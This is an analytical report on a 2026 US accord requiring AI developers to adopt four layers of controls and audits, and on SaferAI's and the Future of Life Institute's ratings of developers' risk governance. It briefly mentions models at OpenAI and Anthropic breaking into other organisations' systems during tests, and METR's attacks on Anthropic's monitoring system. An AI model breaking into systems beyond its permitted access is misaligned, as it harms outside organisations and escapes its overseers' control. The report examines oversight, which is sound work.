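The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the main provisions of the one-page accord and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it, as did Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code. Microsoft did not sign the accord, despite its own commitment to internal audit of frontier AI.

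Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits". The controls in the first layer monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, which is an improvement on checking them only before release. These controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. That last item is probably a response to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

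The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that problems get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The controls are mostly first-line work, the external auditor is an external assurance provider, and the board committee is part of the governing body. The internal team is the hardest to place. If it works for an executive and helps engineers repair faulty controls, it is second line at best. If it is independent of management and only checks whether the engineers have made the repairs, it could be internal audit. The fourth layer mentions internal auditors, which suggests that the drafters had something like a third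 line in mind. But the second layer does not require the team to be independent, so a company could probably satisfy it by renaming the group that already maintains its monitoring software.

The accord also gives auditors a narrower task than the EU code does. They assess whether controls are "operating as intended", while the code calls for assurance that risk management is adequate. If a filter designed to block ten kinds of question about pathogens blocks all ten but misses an eleventh, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended.

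It is also unclear who counts as independent. The EU code defines an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Accenture, which is both Anthropic's paid evaluator and its business partner, might not meet that definition. The accord's four layers contain no such test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. California, by contrast, has created a process for validating AI auditors.

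Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. It also notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. The new accord is more specific than those commitments about who inside a company should check whom, so outsiders at least have a better idea of what to ask.

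### What the signatories have done since

In the accord's first two months, the public heard little about how the companies were carrying it out. On 3 December 2026 their representatives met members of the government's AI task force and set some dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). SpaceX took part in place of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
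|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will introduce the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The order is awkward because an auditor hired in December will have no minimum standards to check against until the end of January, unless a company finishes them early. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has examined anything, so its first review could rest on what managers report about themselves. The companies seem aware of part of this problem. They stressed that standards are needed for auditing internal safety controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

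Competitors who set standards together may also face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. To reduce this risk, the companies might keep their standards vague or let a body outside the industry write them.

Some signatories already had parts of the four layers. OpenAI and Anthropic had board committees before September, and both have since brought in outside evaluators. They had promised to do so more than two weeks before the signing, so the accord wasn't the reason. METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring system are a good example of the outside work that the third layer calls for. It is unclear whether any company has yet appointed an internal team or hired an auditor because of the accord. The White House's account of the December meeting doesn't mention whether the companies will publish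 the auditors' findings or the committees' conclusions. If they don't, outsiders could learn only that the auditors and committees exist.

### A second line that exists on paper

A hypothetical developer with 3,000 employees wants to follow the EU code exactly. It makes its head of research the owner of systemic risk and appoints a vice president to support and monitor risk management. She sits on the executive committee and runs no research or products, so she satisfies the code's independence rule. A board committee oversees the process, and the head of internal audit reports to that committee.

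The vice president has 12 analysts. Nine are on loan from the research department for a year, and the head of research still sets their pay and decides which teams they will rejoin. The vice president's own bonus depends on how many models the company releases on time. She has no computing budget, so she has to ask the research department whenever she wants to repeat a test.

In March the company finishes a model that breaks into a practice network in 8% of attempts. The limit in the company's safety framework is 10%. An analyst thinks that better instructions would push the result over the limit and asks for four days of computing time to test this. The head of research replies that none is free until after the release. The analyst hopes to join his newest team in September and does not press the point. The vice president accurately writes that the available evidence puts the model below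 the limit. The board committee reads her assessment, and the company releases the model on schedule.

The internal auditors later find a complete file showing that the company assigned every responsibility, the vice president signed the risk assessment before the release, and the committee received it. If they check only whether staff followed the framework, they will report no problems. The company could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on much the same evidence, and the vice president's team would be accepted as the internal team in the White House accord.

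The AI Office could still object under Measure 8.2, because a second line that can't repeat a test lacks appropriate computing power. It could also question the analysts' incentives under Measure 8.3. But it would have to know about the refused request, and the company might not count a dispute over four days of computing time as a key decision it must record.

An official or auditor who suspects an arrangement like this should ask to see the second line's refused requests and ask who sets its staff's pay. Without changing its organization chart, the company could then give the vice president her own computing budget, let her set her analysts' pay while they work for her, and stop tying her bonus to release dates.

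## What ratings and surveys show about developers' risk governance

People who rate developers rely mostly on what companies publish, so their scores reflect what a company has promised more than what it does. They can seldom find out, for example, how often a research department refused to give the second line computing time, or who sets the second line's pay.

### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

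The most detailed of these ratings is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. It covers the 12 companies that promised around the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework and then did so. Six others, including Mistral AI, made the same promise but did not publish one, and SaferAI left them out. If each of the six had received zero, the median score for governance would have been about 14% instead of 20%.

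SaferAI's researchers scored every framework on 65 criteria taken from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Each of the four parts counts for a quarter of the overall score. Within each part, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important.

A criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the practice, 25% means it gives sparse details, and 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the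 780 scores, so a company can point to any sentence it thinks the researchers misread.

### Working out Anthropic's score

Anthropic received the highest score for governance, 49%. The total comes from six groups of criteria.

| Group | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 10.9 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 7.8 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
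| Oversight by the board and other bodies | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Governance as a whole | 100% | | about 49 |

The 50% for audit is the average of 75% for external audit and 25% for internal audit, and the difference between the two matters a good deal in the three lines model.

Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them and 41% for treating them. Averaging these with its 49% for governance gives an overall score of 34%.

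The roles that matter most in the three lines model have little effect on this overall score. Internal audit accounts for 2.5% of it, and an executive risk officer for less than 1%. Anthropic would have lost less than one point if it had abolished the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. A single judgment can also change the ranking near the top. OpenAI would have come first if SaferAI had given it 50% for internal audit instead of zero.

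### Governance scores for 12 companies

The table follows SaferAI's overall ranking. The last four columns show individual criteria from the governance part.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Executive risk officer | Central risk function | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
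| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 90% |
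| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SaferAI's main findings on governance agree with these numbers. The median governance score is 20%, eight companies score zero for an executive risk officer, and seven score zero for internal audit. In a smaller finding, SaferAI writes that eight companies scored 10% or less for a culture in which staff can speak up, but the correct number is seven, because its table gives OpenAI 25%.

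SaferAI concludes that no company has a central risk function, although three have scores above zero. NVIDIA gets 50% because it mentions risk management teams with the authority to intervene, but it doesn't explain their roles. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a company has half of what it needs.

Anthropic's 75% is the best score for a risk officer, but SaferAI could not tell whether the officer, who also approves releases, belongs to the first line or the second. The score therefore does not show that Anthropic has an independent second line.

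SaferAI also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it adopted the best practices found among the 12. It might take its management risk committee from G42, its risk officer from Anthropic and its Safety Advisory Group from OpenAI. This company would score 75% for governance, 55 points above the median. The gap is wider than for any other part of the rating. SaferAI suggests that this is mainly because companies haven't adopted existing governance practices, most of which banks and airlines worked out long ago, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

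That seems right for board committees, which two of the 12 already describe well. But the best score is only 50% for internal audit and 50% for a central risk function, so a developer that wants either would have to learn from another industry.

Developers of the most capable models do not seem to promise better governance than others. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all score below the median, while G42 comes second. G42 may be a good example to follow, but SaferAI also considers the possibility that G42 can make bigger promises because its models are further from the frontier, which puts it under less pressure to act on them.

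### What specialists said companies should do

Schuett knew of only one study that mentioned internal audit at companies trying to build AGI. It was a survey he had run with several colleagues, published in 2023 as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 specialists from AGI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) replied.

The specialists rated 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. On average, they agreed with every one, including the statements that companies should have an internal audit team, a chief risk officer and a board risk committee.

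This support is welcome, but respondents did not have to choose between the 50 practices or find the money for any of them. A company that can afford only a few cannot tell from the average response where to start. Schuett and his colleagues also chose whom to invite, and the 41 people who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic. Schuett argues for internal audit in other work, though respondents were free to disagree with him.

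The survey records opinions about what companies should do, so it is not evidence that any company did it or that it would work. But together with SaferAI's scores of zero, it suggests that specialist opposition was not why developers had left out internal audit.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, investigative journalism and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The index has 37 indicators in six domains, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes the average grades and keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace a grade back to particular sentences as they can with SaferAI's scores.

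For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai failed. These grades are only a limited guide to the three lines, because three of the domain's four indicators are about whistleblowing and the other is about the company's legal structure. Risk ownership and independent oversight fall under a different domain, safety frameworks, which has a single grade covering everything in the framework.

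The experts' comments are more useful here than their grades. They want Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, arrange an independent audit and make clear who decides. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They want OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta to set up a way to audit its safety framework. They found no advisory, audit or oversight body at xAI. These comments fit SaferAI's finding that independent checks are the weak point.

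The experts also considered whether companies act in line with their policies. Meta shared details of its whistleblowing policy, and the experts thought it was of reasonable quality. But they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about the company. A rating that covers only safety frameworks would not have reflected this enforcement.

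### Why the two ratings disagree

Five companies appear in both ratings. SaferAI and the institute agree on the best two and put the other three in opposite orders.

| Company | SaferAI: risk governance | Institute: governance and accountability | Institute: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | B− |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | C |

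xAI leads Google DeepMind by only four percentage points in SaferAI's rating, so the reversal is less dramatic than it looks. xAI gains nearly five points over Google DeepMind on culture, more than the whole gap. In its framework, xAI promised to protect whistleblowers, wrote that it takes safety seriously and said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Google DeepMind wrote much less about these topics. The institute's experts, who looked beyond the framework, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

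SaferAI similarly says its ratings differ from others because it scores only explicit commitments in the framework, while others give credit for published research and for reports on particular models. For example, AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. A regulator can use SaferAI's score to see how much a company has committed to, but someone deciding whether to work at xAI would probably learn more from the institute's grade.

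The two ratings also cover different periods. SaferAI scored the policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025, while the institute's experts could also consider the February 2026 version, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. SaferAI had given Anthropic 50% for its policy on halting development. If that score fell to zero, Anthropic's overall score would drop by about 1.6 points, more than its lead over OpenAI. The institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the published order may already have changed.

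The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to rate safety frameworks, although its own experts did the grading. Where the two organizations' ratings agree, they therefore aren't two independent opinions. If SaferAI overlooked an important practice, the institute's experts may have overlooked it too.

### Promises, silence and the raters' own views

A company can score well in SaferAI's ratings for a promise it later breaks. SaferAI acknowledges this limitation and cites xAI, which said in its framework that it would share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Another limitation is that SaferAI checks whether a company describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, so a company could get full marks for hiring an outside auditor who knows nothing about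 AI.

A rating can also be too low because a company doesn't disclose a practice it already has. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced them in the next with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered the company's score for advice and challenge, though the company may have changed only the wording. Similarly, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA received zeros because their safety frameworks give internal auditors no role, but the companies may still have them.

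SaferAI can reasonably argue that a company that doesn't disclose a practice deserves a low score, whatever it does internally. It chose practices that it thinks companies should describe in public, because regulators and customers can't hold a company to a promise it has never made. This argument works well if the rating is meant to measure accountability, but not if readers take it as a measure of safety.

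California law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "our internal auditors will review every release" would gain points from SaferAI, but the state could then enforce that commitment, so the company's lawyers may prefer vaguer wording and a lower score.

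SaferAI's researchers are also judging companies against their own ideas. Campos, Papadatos and Murray helped write both the risk management framework and the rating based on it. They drew on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the criteria are not unusual. But someone who thinks AI companies need a different approach will see low scores as a sign that the companies disagree with SaferAI, rather than that they manage risk badly.

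SaferAI discloses a more direct conflict of interest over G42. It helped write G42's framework, then ranked it third overall and second for governance. The high score may be fair, since SaferAI's advice ought to make a framework better by SaferAI's standards, but an outsider should have scored G42. Leaving G42 out would lower the median governance score only from 20% to 18%, so the finding that most companies score badly doesn't depend on it.

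### How companies have replied

Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral develops open models, which anyone can download and change. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not answered the questionnaire.

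Mistral has a point about some indicators. A company that releases an open model can't monitor everyone who uses it, and users can remove safeguards that work on the company's own servers. But this doesn't justify going without a risk officer, a whistleblowing policy or an internal auditor, especially as the company can't recall a model after release. Z.ai also releases open models, yet it answered the questionnaire and ranked above Mistral.

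Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the questionnaire either. It was the first time xAI had not answered since the index's first edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI did answer, and so could describe practices they had not made public. The institute could not verify their answers independently, so part of the advantage of answering may come from a company's willingness to describe its own practices.

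### Whether better scores mean fewer incidents

Nobody has shown that companies with higher scores have fewer or less serious incidents. SaferAI writes that companies could become substantially safer by adopting one another's best practices, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that better frameworks reduce risk.

The events of 2026 neither support nor refute that assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest governance scores among the companies in both ratings, yet both discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. However, these two companies run some of the most capable agents, so they have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Anthropic also found its incidents by searching records of old tests, and a company that never does this will have fewer incidents on record.

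With only 12 companies and few incidents, a comparison of scores and incidents would mostly reflect how capable each company's models are and how much it discloses. It would be easier to test whether the scores predict that a company keeps its promises. Researchers could list the dated or countable promises in each framework, such as publishing test results with every major release, and check a year later how many each company had kept. SaferAI itself suggests comparing commitments with model reports, case studies and interviews. If companies with high scores broke their promises as often as the rest, a developer could raise its score just by improving the wording of its framework.
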